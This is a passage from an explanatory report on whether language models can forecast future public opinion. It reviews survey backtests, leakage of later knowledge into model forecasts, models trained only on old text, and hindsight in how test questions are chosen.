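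The individual results are less impressive than the average. On 14 of the 16 items, the model's forecast was within three points of the 2010 value, close to a no-change forecast but usually moving in the right direction. The other two items, marijuana and spending on health care, account for almost half of the total improvement. On those 14 items, the model forecast far too little change where opinion moved fast. Support for allowing abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model forecast 46%. The share who thought the country spent too little on improving the position of Black Americans rose from 34% to 51%, but the model forecast 37%.

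Ghenis reports that the model got the direction of change right on 15 of 16 items, but the results table marks two as wrong. One is the share of liberals, which did not change, so there was no direction to predict. The other is opposition to the death penalty, which rose from 32% to 40% when the model had forecast a fall to 30%. Ghenis also notes that all of the items had changed over time and that choosing such items may make the model look better. In the introduction, Ghenis claims that language models beat standard statistical methods, such as extending a straight line, by a factor of 2.2, but the 16-item results compare the model only with a forecast of no change.

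A second test avoided the training cutoff problem by using survey answers collected between April and December 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The prompt described the model as a social scientist in 2021 and listed past results. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11% in 1973 to 42% in 2010 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, with a 90% chance that the share would fall between 66% and 72%, but the survey result was 54.7%.

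The error was therefore 14.3 points over three years. The naive baseline would have given 62%, an error of about 7 points. Even extending the pace of 2010 to 2021 would have given roughly 67%, slightly closer than the model's forecast. GPT-4o also forecast 73% support for legal marijuana, with an interval from 70% to 76%, but the result was 68.5%, so both intervals missed. Two items are too few to show how often GPT-4o beats the naive baseline, but they are enough to cast doubt on intervals only six points wide.

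#### Was the reversal real?

Ghenis found that between 2021 and 2024, acceptance of same-sex relations fell by 7 points among Republicans, 5 among Democrats and 2 among independents. It fell by 10 points among people aged 18 to 29, from 79% to 69%, and by 7 to 10 points in every older group. Cohort replacement cannot explain these declines. If about one adult in twenty was replaced in those three years, replacement alone should have raised acceptance by about a point, since young adults were still more accepting than older ones. Either people changed their minds or the survey measured their views differently.

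Ghenis offers two readings of the miss. The first is that it exposes a basic weakness of language models, which extend trends and fail at turning points. The second is that the fall may be temporary noise from a polarised election year, and that what matters is where values settle once people are richer and better informed. As evidence that prosperity matters, Ghenis cites acceptance of 67% in the top quarter of incomes and 43% in the bottom quarter, but acknowledges that this does not show income causes the difference.

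On the second reading, the forecast is about what people would think under abundance. That is a conditional claim, or a claim about considered preferences, so a survey taken in 2024 cannot refute it. Ghenis may be right that the long rise will resume, but a backtest tests nothing if the forecaster can count hits as skill and dismiss misses as noise.

#### Forecasts to 2100

Ghenis also published GPT-4o's forecasts for the rest of the century, with 80% intervals, and describes them as predictions to check later, not as reliable projections. By 2100, the great majority of adults will have been born after the forecasts were made.

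| Share of Americans who | Survey, 2024 | Forecast for 2030 | Forecast for 2050 | Forecast for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| see nothing wrong with same-sex relations | 55% | 66% (57 to 75) | 75% (64 to 86) | 80% (69 to 91) |
| want marijuana to be legal | 68% | 72% (57 to 87) | 80% (57 to 103) | 80% (57 to 103) |
| would allow abortion for any reason | 60% | 60% (51 to 69) | 60% (42 to 78) | 60% (37 to 83) |
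| oppose the death penalty | 40% | 42% (33 to 51) | 45% (34 to 56) | 55% (32 to 78) |
| think most people can be trusted | 25% | 28% (21 to 35) | 27% (18 to 36) | 27% (18 to 36) |

The intervals deserve more suspicion than the forecasts. Some extend above 100%, putting support for legal marijuana as high as 103% of Americans. For three of these five items, the interval is no wider for 2100 than for 2050, although another fifty years should add uncertainty. Ghenis set the widths using a three-year test, from 2021 to 2024, of the model's 80% intervals on 17 items. The original intervals contained the result only 59% of the time, so Ghenis widened them all by 21%, including those for forecasts more than seventy years ahead.

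### When the survey itself changes

A backtest treats the later survey as the truth, but the General Social Survey changed how it collects answers during the period that Ghenis studied. Interviewers visited people at home until 2020. The pandemic wave of 2021 mixed several methods, and since 2022 most respondents have answered on the web. The method can affect the answers people give, which survey researchers call a mode effect. Someone who disapproves of same-sex relations may hide this from an interviewer and admit it on a web form, so the percentage who approve can fall without anyone changing their mind. Ghenis says that NORC, which runs the survey, has not published official figures for converting between the methods.

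The switch from home interviews to web forms affects the two tests differently. The 14-year test compares home interviews in 2010 with web forms in 2024, so the switch may account for some of the change that the model captured or missed. Most of the forecasts were small shifts in one direction, so a mode effect in that direction would have made the model look more accurate than it was. The switch is a weaker explanation for the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations from 61% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, because the 2022 wave was already mostly on the web and the 2024 wave used the same approach.

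Kim and Lee also checked how much the choice of survey can matter. They used software to find other American polls that had asked the same question as the General Social Survey in the same year. Across 579 matches, the results differed by 11 points on average. Imperfect matches and differences in wording probably explain some of that gap, but it is much larger than the 2.8 points by which Ghenis's model beat the naive baseline. Scoring against the same survey series avoids most of this variation, provided the series itself stays comparable.

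### The same weakness in other countries

Two studies from autumn 2026 cover many more countries and mostly newer models, but they do not test true forecasts because the models could have learned the results from their training text. For *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 10,360 cases in which an international survey asked the same question in the same country in two different years. The data cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The researchers asked six models to predict the spread of answers in each year and counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the real spread on a scale from 0 to 1, which is ten percentage points for a question with two options.

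The best model, GPT-5.4, was accurate for both years in 80% of the cases where opinion had barely changed, but in only 20% of those where it had changed most. Like the model in Ghenis's main test, it underestimated how much opinion changed. When it predicted any change, it typically captured 60% of a moderate change, 38% of a large one and 26% of a very large one.

Saha and colleagues also tried a static forecast, in which they asked each model for a single answer with no year attached and used it for both years. Unlike the naive baseline, this forecast starts from the model's own guess rather than a survey result. It beat the dated predictions where change was small or moderate, which covers nearly four-fifths of the cases. The dated predictions did better where change was large. Arithmetic guaranteed this for the very largest changes, because a single guess can hardly be within 0.10 of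 two results that are 0.20 or more apart.

How often the models got the direction of a large change right depended heavily on the subject. They were right in 94% of cases about family life, but in only about half of those about democracy or social inequality, which is no better than chance. Many of the items in Ghenis's study concern personal morality, whereas a sea barrier involves taxes, risk and public works, so it is closer to the subjects where the models did worst.

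Besides failing to foresee reversals, models can understate changes that have already happened. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four recent models with survey data on how values in 40 countries had shifted since about 1999. It placed each country on a map with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. With no year in the prompt, the models placed countries close to their latest surveyed position, but the survey wave that matched best was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models covered between 45% and 68% of the distance.

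Six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, had clearly reversed their earlier trend. With four models, this gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. The models produced a sharp turn at the right time in seven cases, and the shift was at least half as large as the country's in only four of those.

To test whether the models had captured when each country changed or only the general drift towards secular and self-expressive values, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's movements between periods and checked whether the match with the surveys got worse. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash's movements matched the surveys clearly better in the right order in every version of the test. Qwen3.6-Plus produced the largest movements for the steadily changing countries and so captured the most change, but its movements matched the surveys no better in the right order than in a random one. A model can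 therefore get the overall direction right without any information about a country's history.

### How well people forecast attitudes

Language models might still be worth using if human experts did worse. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, ran two forecasting tournaments on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and gave the entrants past data to work from. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. One of those methods was the naive baseline, a random walk, whose best forecast is the last observed value. The social scientists did better if they had expertise in the subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data.

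A Swedish group has done better with a theory of why opinions spread, which it had used in 2019 to explain past trends. In this theory, liberals respond mainly to moral arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while conservatives respond to these and to arguments about authority and purity. An opinion that people can defend on grounds of harm or fairness can therefore win converts on both sides. To measure this "argument advantage", the researchers show people a list of general arguments and ask which support an opinion and which support its opposite. The score runs from −1 to 1.

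In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) turned the score into a forecast. They used the log-odds of an opinion, log(*y* / (1 − *y*)), where *y* is the share of people who hold it. This scale keeps forecasts between 0 and 100%. Each year the log-odds rise by about 0.24 times the argument advantage. An opinion that half the population holds starts with log-odds of 0. If its advantage is 0.2, its log-odds rise by 0.048 a year and reach 0.384 after eight years, which corresponds to 59% of the population.

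They tested the method on 63 items from the General Social Survey, forecasting 2018 from 2010. The typical error (root mean square) was 4.5 points, compared with 5.3 for extending each item's trend and 6.7 for the naive baseline. When they forecast 2018 from 2016, the method no longer beat the trend. Raters scored the arguments well after 2010, so they had lived through most of the changes their ratings were used to predict. This may matter little, because people who held an opinion and people who rejected it gave it similar scores.

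The Swedish group's method cut the error of the naive baseline by a third over eight years. By the same measure, the language model in Ghenis's main test cut it by 29% over fourteen years. The items and horizons differ, so the two figures do not show which is better. But they suggest that a large language model has yet to outperform a method that uses one number per opinion, which the Swedish group can get by asking about a hundred people to tick boxes.

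Strimling and colleagues also forecast 102 opinions up to 2030. Their paper appeared in April 2022, but according to its text they made the forecasts before the survey released its next results in late 2021, so those results cannot have influenced the forecasts. However, those results came from the pandemic wave, so the change in survey method makes it harder to test the forecasts against them.

### Nine centuries of text

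Cohort replacement is complete over a century. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attempted backtests on this scale. They worried that AI systems trained on today's preferences could entrench today's moral errors, and wanted methods that anticipate moral progress. There were no opinion polls in the thirteenth century, so they built substitutes by further training Meta's Llama 3 models on 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, sorted by century. This produced 18 models, a small and a large one for each of nine centuries.

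The researchers then put several thousand questions about moral dilemmas, values and world views to each century's model and condensed its answers into a profile of 19 numbers. In a task called PG-Predict, a separate model works through the centuries in order, receiving the moral preferences of each century's model and adjusting to them. Its score, out of 45, measures how closely its profile matches those of the nine century models, with more weight on later centuries.

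One group of methods, the counterpart of the naive baseline, adjusted to the current century. Another extrapolated preferences one or two centuries ahead and adjusted to those. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the methods that only followed the present scored 31.7 and 31.3. The extrapolating methods scored between 29.8 and 31.3, so forecasting did not improve the scores. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to grade answers, the best extrapolating method scored 29.5 and the best following method 23.3. But some of those runs damaged the model so badly that it stopped giving usable answers, and such rounds scored zero, so the second comparison partly reflects which runs broke down. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

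The larger difficulty is that what Qiu and colleagues call the ground truth comes from language models. A version of Llama 3 represents the thirteenth century, and it had learned from an enormous amount of modern text before it was trained on medieval writing. Another language model had cleaned the historical texts and put them into modern English. The questions also seem modern; one published example concerns a university student who missed a graded assignment. The models for different centuries gave similar answers to basic moral questions, which Qiu and colleagues read as a sign that some parts of morality are stable. The similarity could equally mean that the models retained the influence of modern text, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends. PG-Predict therefore measures how well one model agrees with another, without using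 any historical person's answers.

### A test on people who were unborn

Existing surveys allow a closer match to the assembly's task. The General Social Survey began in 1972 and records each respondent's age. A researcher could set the as-of date at 1990, give the model only the results up to then, and ask it to predict the answers of Americans aged 18 to 33 in 2024, all of whom were born in 1990 or later. Adults born after 1972 first appeared in the survey around 1990, so several decades of such cohorts are available.

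A better naive baseline than the views of all adults in 1990 is the views of people who were aged 18 to 33 that year. Young adults often differ from their elders in any decade, so comparing the new cohort with all adults would mix up the effects of being young and being born later. A more demanding baseline would assume that each cohort differs from the one before it by as much as the last two cohorts differed from each other. The survey has averaged a little over 2,000 respondents a wave, so a single wave might contain only about 500 people in this age group, which gives a sampling error of roughly four percentage points either way. Combining several waves would reduce this error.

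None of the studies above scored its forecasts in this way. Some of the comparisons by Saha and colleagues span more than thirty years, long enough for many adults in the later survey to have been born after the earlier one, but they scored whole countries and name data on smaller groups as a next step. The main obstacle to the test is now finding a model that can be limited to what was known in 1990, rather than the survey record, because almost every language model in use was trained on a great deal of text by and about people born since then.

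## Hindsight in tests on the past, and models trained only on old text

If a present-day model does well on the 1990 test, leakage may have inflated its score. Leakage is knowledge of later events that reaches a model in a backtest.

### How later knowledge reaches a model

Searching the training data for the test questions and their answers would miss most leakage. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives an example from finance. On 28 July 2020 a headline reported that Kodak's shares had tripled on news of a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Suppose a researcher shows a model this headline and asks whether the news is good for the share price. The training data probably also include the next day's report that the shares had closed up another 318%. The model could then answer from what it learned about the event and its consequence, even if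 the researcher's question never appeared in the training data.

Information about later opinions leaks in the same way. A model asked to predict, as of 2010, how many Americans will want marijuana to be legal in 2024 has probably read about the states that legalised the drug, the shops that opened and the politicians who changed sides, even if it never saw the survey result. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the later state of the world as a common cause of both the outcome and the text, so the text contains information about the outcome even if it never mentions it.

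Later knowledge also changes how a model interprets old documents. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) consider a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify its tone as optimistic, whereas one also trained on text about the 2008 crash might classify it as negative. The article contains no later information to remove, so cleaning the input cannot help. A survey backtest has the same problem when its prompt lists only old results.

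Removing names and dates does not reliably prevent hindsight. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of an investor call with names, numbers, places and dates removed. It correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. A survey question about same-sex relations would be much easier to identify, since its wording reveals the subject.

Web search can also expose models to later information. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) tested three models on questions whose answers came after all three training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised them. The models could search only web pages dated before the as-of date. Even so, 17 to 19% of the reasoning behind their forecasts, weighted by its influence, relied on later information. Some pages carried the wrong date, and others had changed since publication.

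### Telling a model to ignore what it has learned

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this method simulated ignorance and tests it on nine models with about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions resolved before every model's training cutoff, and about 270 resolved after every cutoff. The instruction was therefore needed only for the first group, because the second group's answers came too late to be in any model's training data.

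Li and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both groups of questions. Without it, they did far better on the older ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of this gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and international affairs. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, a backtest on famous changes in public opinion is closer to the politics questions than to the business ones, since newspapers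 have covered the acceptance of same-sex marriage far more than any quarterly sales figure.

The models' written reasoning showed little sign of the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning under the instruction, about 98% of it contained no reference to later events. Models trained specifically to reason did slightly better than the others on this measure (98.8% against 98.2%) but had a larger remaining gap (0.097 against 0.067). One Gemini model gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. Its reasoning cited the rarity of such ceasefires and gave 10 to 20% as a starting point. That reasoning is sensible, but a reader could not tell whether the final drop to 4% came from judgement or from memory of the outcome.

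Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on both groups of questions (0.232 and 0.243), which suggests that the older questions were not easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ran to about the end of the year, scored 0.136. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither model could have known about (0.23 against 0.21), so greater general ability does not explain its lead on the 2024 questions.

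Lopez-Lira and colleagues found a clearer failure when they told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% of the time afterwards. For quarters after its real training cutoff, accuracy fell to 40%, although there were few such quarters. When a model has already seen the outcomes, researchers cannot tell from its answers alone whether it is forecasting or remembering. Even a low score under the instruction would not have shown that the model had ignored what it knew, they add, because it might only have been imitating a worse forecaster.

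### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the older questions, they conclude that it remembered some of the answers. Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale, so the check wrongly indicated leakage in those four.

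A model's training data legitimately contain more information about events soon after its cutoff than about later ones. Data that end in August show who was leading the polls then, which helps predict an election in October but helps much less with one the following spring. Zhang and Stadie call this advantage recency. It fades with distance from the cutoff, so it produces the same pattern as leakage.

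They prove that the scores cannot separate the effect of leakage from that of recency, however many questions the researcher collects. Suppose a model averages 0.13 on questions before its cutoff and 0.20 on those after it. Without leakage, its score on the older questions could have been anything from 0.13, if recency explains the whole difference, to 1, the worst possible score. Equal scores before and after the cutoff would not rule out leakage either, because leakage could have hidden that the model found the older questions harder.

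### How much a partial memory helps

A model need not remember an answer outright for leakage to matter. Let *p* be the forecast it would have made honestly, *y* the true outcome, and *w* the fraction of the distance towards the truth that leaked knowledge moves the forecast. The new forecast is

*P* = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wy*.

Subtracting *y* from both sides gives the new error:

*P* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*p* − *y*).

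The error is multiplied by 1 − *w*, so the squared error is multiplied by (1 − *w*)². The share of squared error that disappears is therefore 1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*).

If a model without leaked knowledge gives a 50% chance to an event that then happens, its squared error is 0.25. Leaked knowledge that moves the forecast halfway to the truth (*w* = 0.5) raises it to 75% and cuts the squared error to 0.0625, a reduction of three quarters. The reduction is 51% with *w* = 0.3 and still 19% with *w* = 0.1.

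The same algebra applies to survey percentages. Support for legal marijuana reached 68% in 2024, and the model in Ghenis's main test forecast 60%. A model that would have forecast 52% without later text, but that moved halfway to the true figure because of training on later text, would also have forecast 60%. Ghenis measured absolute error, which falls only by the share *w*, so leakage distorts that score less than it distorts a squared one. Leakage would still have halved the error in this example, and we can't tell from the forecast alone whether this happened.

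Under this formula, leakage reduces the squared error by (*p* − *y*)² × *w*(2 − *w*), so the reduction is largest where the forecast without hindsight would have been furthest wrong and the later text covered the subject well. A model can gain almost nothing from hindsight on an opinion that hardly moved, but it can gain a lot on a famous reversal or a rapid change, such as the two items behind almost half of the model's advantage in Ghenis's main test.

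Zhang and Stadie checked the formula by planting leakage. They gave two copies of the same model extra training on 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), including invented news reports related to 988 forecasting questions. The reports stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. A single report improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. With 64 reports, the benefit rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest, as the formula predicts, although the formula overstated the benefit for the hardest fifth. The formula also assumes that leaked knowledge always pulls a forecast towards the truth, which would not hold if a model remembered a mistaken news report.

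### Two remedies

Zhang and Stadie argue that a backtest is usable if the researcher can add one piece of information from outside it. The first such piece is a known training cutoff. Knowledge that doesn't come from having seen the outcomes should fade gradually with time, whereas memory of outcomes stops where the training data stop. The size of a sudden jump in the model's error at the cutoff therefore measures the leakage close to that date, but not the leakage years earlier.

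The other remedy uses a second, clean model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. The two models need not be equally accurate, but their accuracy without leakage must decline at a similar rate. Suppose the score of the model under test goes from 0.13 on questions from before its cutoff to 0.20 on later ones, while the clean model goes from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same questions. Recency and difficulty then account for 0.03 of the 0.07 change, and leakage accounts for the other 0.04. Adding that 0.04 back gives a corrected score of 0.17 on the older questions. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in their main model when they used a properly matched clean model, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they deliberately used a much weaker one, GPT-3.5-Turbo.

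In their tests of leading models, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear jump (0.078) at its own cutoff. Five others that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison showed no significant leakage at the dates tested. Those five may still have some leakage, because the tests would usually have missed an effect smaller than about 0.05.

Zhang and Stadie agree with Li and colleagues that instructions do not suppress memory, but their objection applies to Li and colleagues' headline figure, the remaining 52%, because it is a before-and-after comparison. The human scores rule out a difference in difficulty but not a difference in how up to date the models' knowledge was. The comparison on late-2024 questions has a similar weakness, because DeepSeek's training data included several more months of ordinary news as well as some of the answers. However, both models were instructed to use nothing from after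 January 2023, so any benefit from the news of autumn 2024 breached the instruction, whether or not the model remembered a particular answer. The conclusion that the instruction fails therefore still holds, but the 52% does not measure how many answers the models had memorised.

Li and colleagues and Zhang and Stadie still disagree about the size of the effect. Li and colleagues report that error jumps suddenly at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. This is their best evidence, because recency should not produce a sudden jump. But Zhang and Stadie mostly found no jumps in closely related models, and their tests would have detected jumps that large. The two studies used different model versions, questions and prompts. Li and colleagues also did not subtract the changes in a clean model's scores, so some of their jump may come from the mix of questions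 in each quarter. They would abandon backtests on anything before a model's cutoff, whereas Zhang and Stadie would keep them and correct the score.

For backtests of public opinion, the stricter advice is probably right for now, because neither remedy fits well. The General Social Survey produces results about every two years, so very few outcomes fall close to any cutoff. Opinion also moves slowly, so text written just before the cutoff helps predict a survey taken just after it, and there may be no jump to find. A clean model for a test from 1990 to 2024 would have to be trained only on text from before the end of 1990, yet lose accuracy over time as a modern model does. Zhang and Stadie observe that a model old enough to be clean on every question may be too outdated to stand in for the one being tested.

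Researchers can also try to train models to ignore later evidence instead of asking them to. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, rewarded models for citing only evidence from before the as-of date, which cut the share of claims that used later evidence from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. But they counted claims in the models' stated reasoning, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a forecast can still benefit from hindsight even when the stated reasoning shows no sign of it.

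### Models that have read nothing later

A time-bounded model avoids the problem at its source, since its developers train it from scratch only on text written before a chosen date. The models in ProgressGym, by contrast, had learned from modern text first. Three time-bounded models or families are prominent:

| Model | Training text ends | Amount of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie | before 1930 | 260 billion tokens |
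| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B (a family of models) | various dates from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe how they built TypewriterLM and how hard it is to keep later text out. Almost 98% of its training text comes from Harvard Library's digitised books. Modern librarians had added stamps, catalogue numbers and notes, which the team removed. The library also dates some journals by the year they began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could get into the training text. The team traced two of the model's anachronisms, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such volumes. Another such model, Talkie, correctly named the American president of 1936.

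Modern language and attitudes can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions, because living people or modern models normally write the example answers. Luo and colleagues instead composed every example answer from words in a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". Talkie's developers used feedback from a modern AI system at this stage.

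To measure what still got through, Luo and colleagues tested several time-bounded models on 1,744 historical events, some before and some after each model's cutoff. Even by a lenient standard, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the later events. This is only partly reassuring, because the models also did poorly on events before their cutoffs. The conversational version of Talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5% of those earlier events, and the better version of TypewriterLM only 6.2%. A model that can date so few events from its own period would rarely date a later one, even if its training data included some text about it.

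A quiz about events also fails to detect leakage of later values, which matters most for simulated preferences. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have absorbed social values from after 1913 and that this is hard to detect. A model that cannot name any event of the 1960s could still have picked up a 1960s view of marriage from a misdated journal.

#### Using them in a backtest

In principle, researchers can use these models to test forecasts about people who were not yet born at the as-of date. Everyone under 42 in the first General Social Survey, in 1972, was born in 1930 or later, after Talkie's training text ends. But Gallup's polls began only in 1935, so a researcher using a 1930 as-of date would have no earlier results to put in the prompt and no last observed value for the naive baseline. The later Ranke models suit this purpose better because their training text ends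 after a decade of polling.

Financial researchers have built models that are even closer to the 1990 test. According to Luo and colleagues, several teams have trained families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Respondents aged 18 to 22 in the 2024 survey were all born after 2000, so the earliest of these models could forecast their answers without having been trained on any text about their lives. One wave might include only about 150 such respondents, which gives a sampling error of around eight points either way. The models are also small by current standards, so if one did badly, it would be hard to tell whether the future was unpredictable or the model was weak.

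### How well they represent their own period

Before using a time-bounded model to forecast later opinion, a researcher would want to know whether it represents its own period properly. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies who is speaking and when. One asks how, in 1922, the Indian physician, nationalist and historian Baman Das Basu would have described the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu's real answer was that Indians themselves had begun it, well before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 British colonial report that credits Macaulay.

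Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. One, likelihood scoring, compared the probability each model assigned to the real historical answer with the probabilities it assigned to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie scored highest in every category. It gave the real answer a higher probability than the alternatives in 39.5% of the fill-in-the-gap questions, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same size and design trained on modern web text. On knowledge and inference questions, the difference was smaller, at 44.0% against 34.1%.

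In the other test, the models wrote their own answers, and another model judged how well these fitted the period and speaker. Talkie did much worse here. When asked to write a passage or a line of dialogue, its conversational version scored 32.9, against 71.7 for GPT-5.6 and 71.4 for GPT-6 Astra, on a scale where genuine historical passages average 90. The commercial models even matched the style of a given date more accurately. On average, GPT-6 Astra's answers read as if written four years from the target date, and Talkie's nearly thirteen.

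The two results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. Writing one convincing answer requires following a complicated instruction, and a large modern model can reason at length before answering. Likelihood scoring measures how a model distributes probability over many possible answers. A simulated opinion poll depends on that distribution, so likelihood is the more relevant score. But Talkie's lead on it partly reflects style. Underwood and colleagues point out that wording largely determines the probability of a long answer, and a modern model may give a genuine Victorian sentence a low probability merely because it sounds Victorian. They also conclude that no model yet scores well enough to support research on how attitudes varied between groups and periods.

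A model's success in free writing is no evidence against hindsight, because it may have learned to imitate the 1880s from what later historians wrote about them. Underwood and colleagues found that even the best models exaggerated whatever now seems strange about the period. Characters said "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have done so, and women were implausibly pious. If a simulation exaggerates how much people in the past differed from us, it would also exaggerate how much later generations changed their minds.

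### What a model of 1930 can stand for

Even a model trained on no text from after its period does not represent the public of that period. Surviving books and newspapers overrepresent people who could write, publish and have their work preserved. Harvard Library, for example, is unlikely to hold a farm labourer's opinions about marriage and taxes from 1913.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic users of such models, but in *Time Machine Experiments* they deny that conversations with a model establish what people in 1930 believed. They had 240 people in the United States and Britain predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and talk with that model. Before the conversation, participants tended to think that people had valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than today. This belief disappeared on average among those who talked to Talkie, but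 barely changed among those who talked to GPT-5.5. The experiment shows that talking to Talkie affected what living people believe about the past.

They set four conditions for drawing valid conclusions from such an experiment. Researchers must document the texts behind the model and say whom it does and does not claim to represent. They must show that the time boundary holds throughout the system participants use, including its prompts, search tools and safety filters, and not only in the original model. They must report how they wrote the prompts and selected the answers, since these choices could create the contrast between past and present that the study reports. Lastly, they must say what they held constant in the comparison group. Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability as well as in its cutoff, so researchers cannot attribute the effect to the cutoff alone.

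The third condition matters especially for simulated preferences. Yakura and colleagues drew 25 answers from each model on each question and chose one to represent the model. On euthanasia and on smacking children, the answers were split between approval and disapproval, but participants saw only one side. Showing one answer was reasonable for a guessing game, but a simulated poll would have to report the split.

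Yakura and colleagues also compared Talkie's judgements with old Gallup polls. They agreed on five of eight questions, while coin tosses would match four on average. The polls date from the mid-1930s to the 1960s, so some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in opinion after 1930. Eight questions are also far too few to show that the model's opinions matched the public's.

### Hindsight in the choice of questions

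Replacing the model does not remove hindsight from the people who design the test. A researcher who builds a backtest today already knows which opinions changed, and testing only those opinions can distort the result. Suppose a survey repeats 100 questions over 20 years. The liberal answer gains 15 points on 20 of them, and nothing changes on the other 80. One forecaster predicts no change. Another, who knows nothing about any of the subjects, always predicts a six-point gain for the liberal answer.

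| Average error in points | Predicts no change | Always predicts a gain of six |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 questions that changed | 15 | 9 |
| The 80 questions that did not | 0 | 6 |
| All 100 questions | 3.0 | 6.6 |

The second forecaster's error is more than twice the first's on the full list, but 40% smaller on the 20 questions that changed. A time-bounded model with a similar tendency would benefit just as much from being scored only on those questions, even though it was trained on no later text.

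Yakura and colleagues chose questions this way for a guessing game. They ranked General Social Survey questions by how much opinion had changed between the first and latest waves, then kept the one with the largest change in each subject area. The resulting list gave participants interesting contrasts between past and present, but it would make a very misleading backtest.

Choosing at random from all the questions asked in 1990 would be fairer, but some hindsight would remain. The researcher can score only questions that the survey asked again, and its organisers decided which ones to keep after seeing how society had changed. Yakura and colleagues required every question to make sense to readers both in 1930 and today. They reworded a 1936 question about "the birth control movement", because present-day participants would not recognise it as an organised campaign, and dropped questions they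 could not fix. A backtest also needs comparable questions, so it leaves out cases where a later generation stopped caring about a question or began to ask a different one. In 1990 the General Social Survey had not yet begun to ask regularly about same-sex marriage, so a list drawn from that year's questions would miss one of the largest changes that followed.

Researchers can limit the effect of hindsight by fixing the list of questions, their wording and the scoring method before they run any model, and by publishing the results for every question. This stops them from leaving out failures, but they still know how the period turned out when they make these choices. Only a prospective test, in which they record the forecast before the outcome exists, removes that knowledge.

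## Whether success on the past carries over to people not yet born

Suppose that somebody runs the 1990 test properly, with a time-bounded model and 100 questions fixed in advance. The model's forecasts for 2024 are off by three points on average, and those of the naive baseline by eight. Leakage cannot explain this result, so the model must have learned something about how opinion changes. The organisers of the citizens' assembly would like to conclude that a similar model, trained on text up to the present, will be about as accurate about the residents of 2105. Their argument needs three premises:

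1. The model's errors about a past cohort were small.
2. The process that changes people's values works in the same way now as it did then.
3. The questions that will matter in 2105 resemble the ones in the test.

Conclusion: The model's errors about people born in 2070 will be small.

The backtest directly supports only the claim about past errors. The other two premises go beyond what it tested. Every forecast depends on unproven assumptions like these, so lack of proof alone is not an objection. They should be judged by how much reason there is to believe them in this case.

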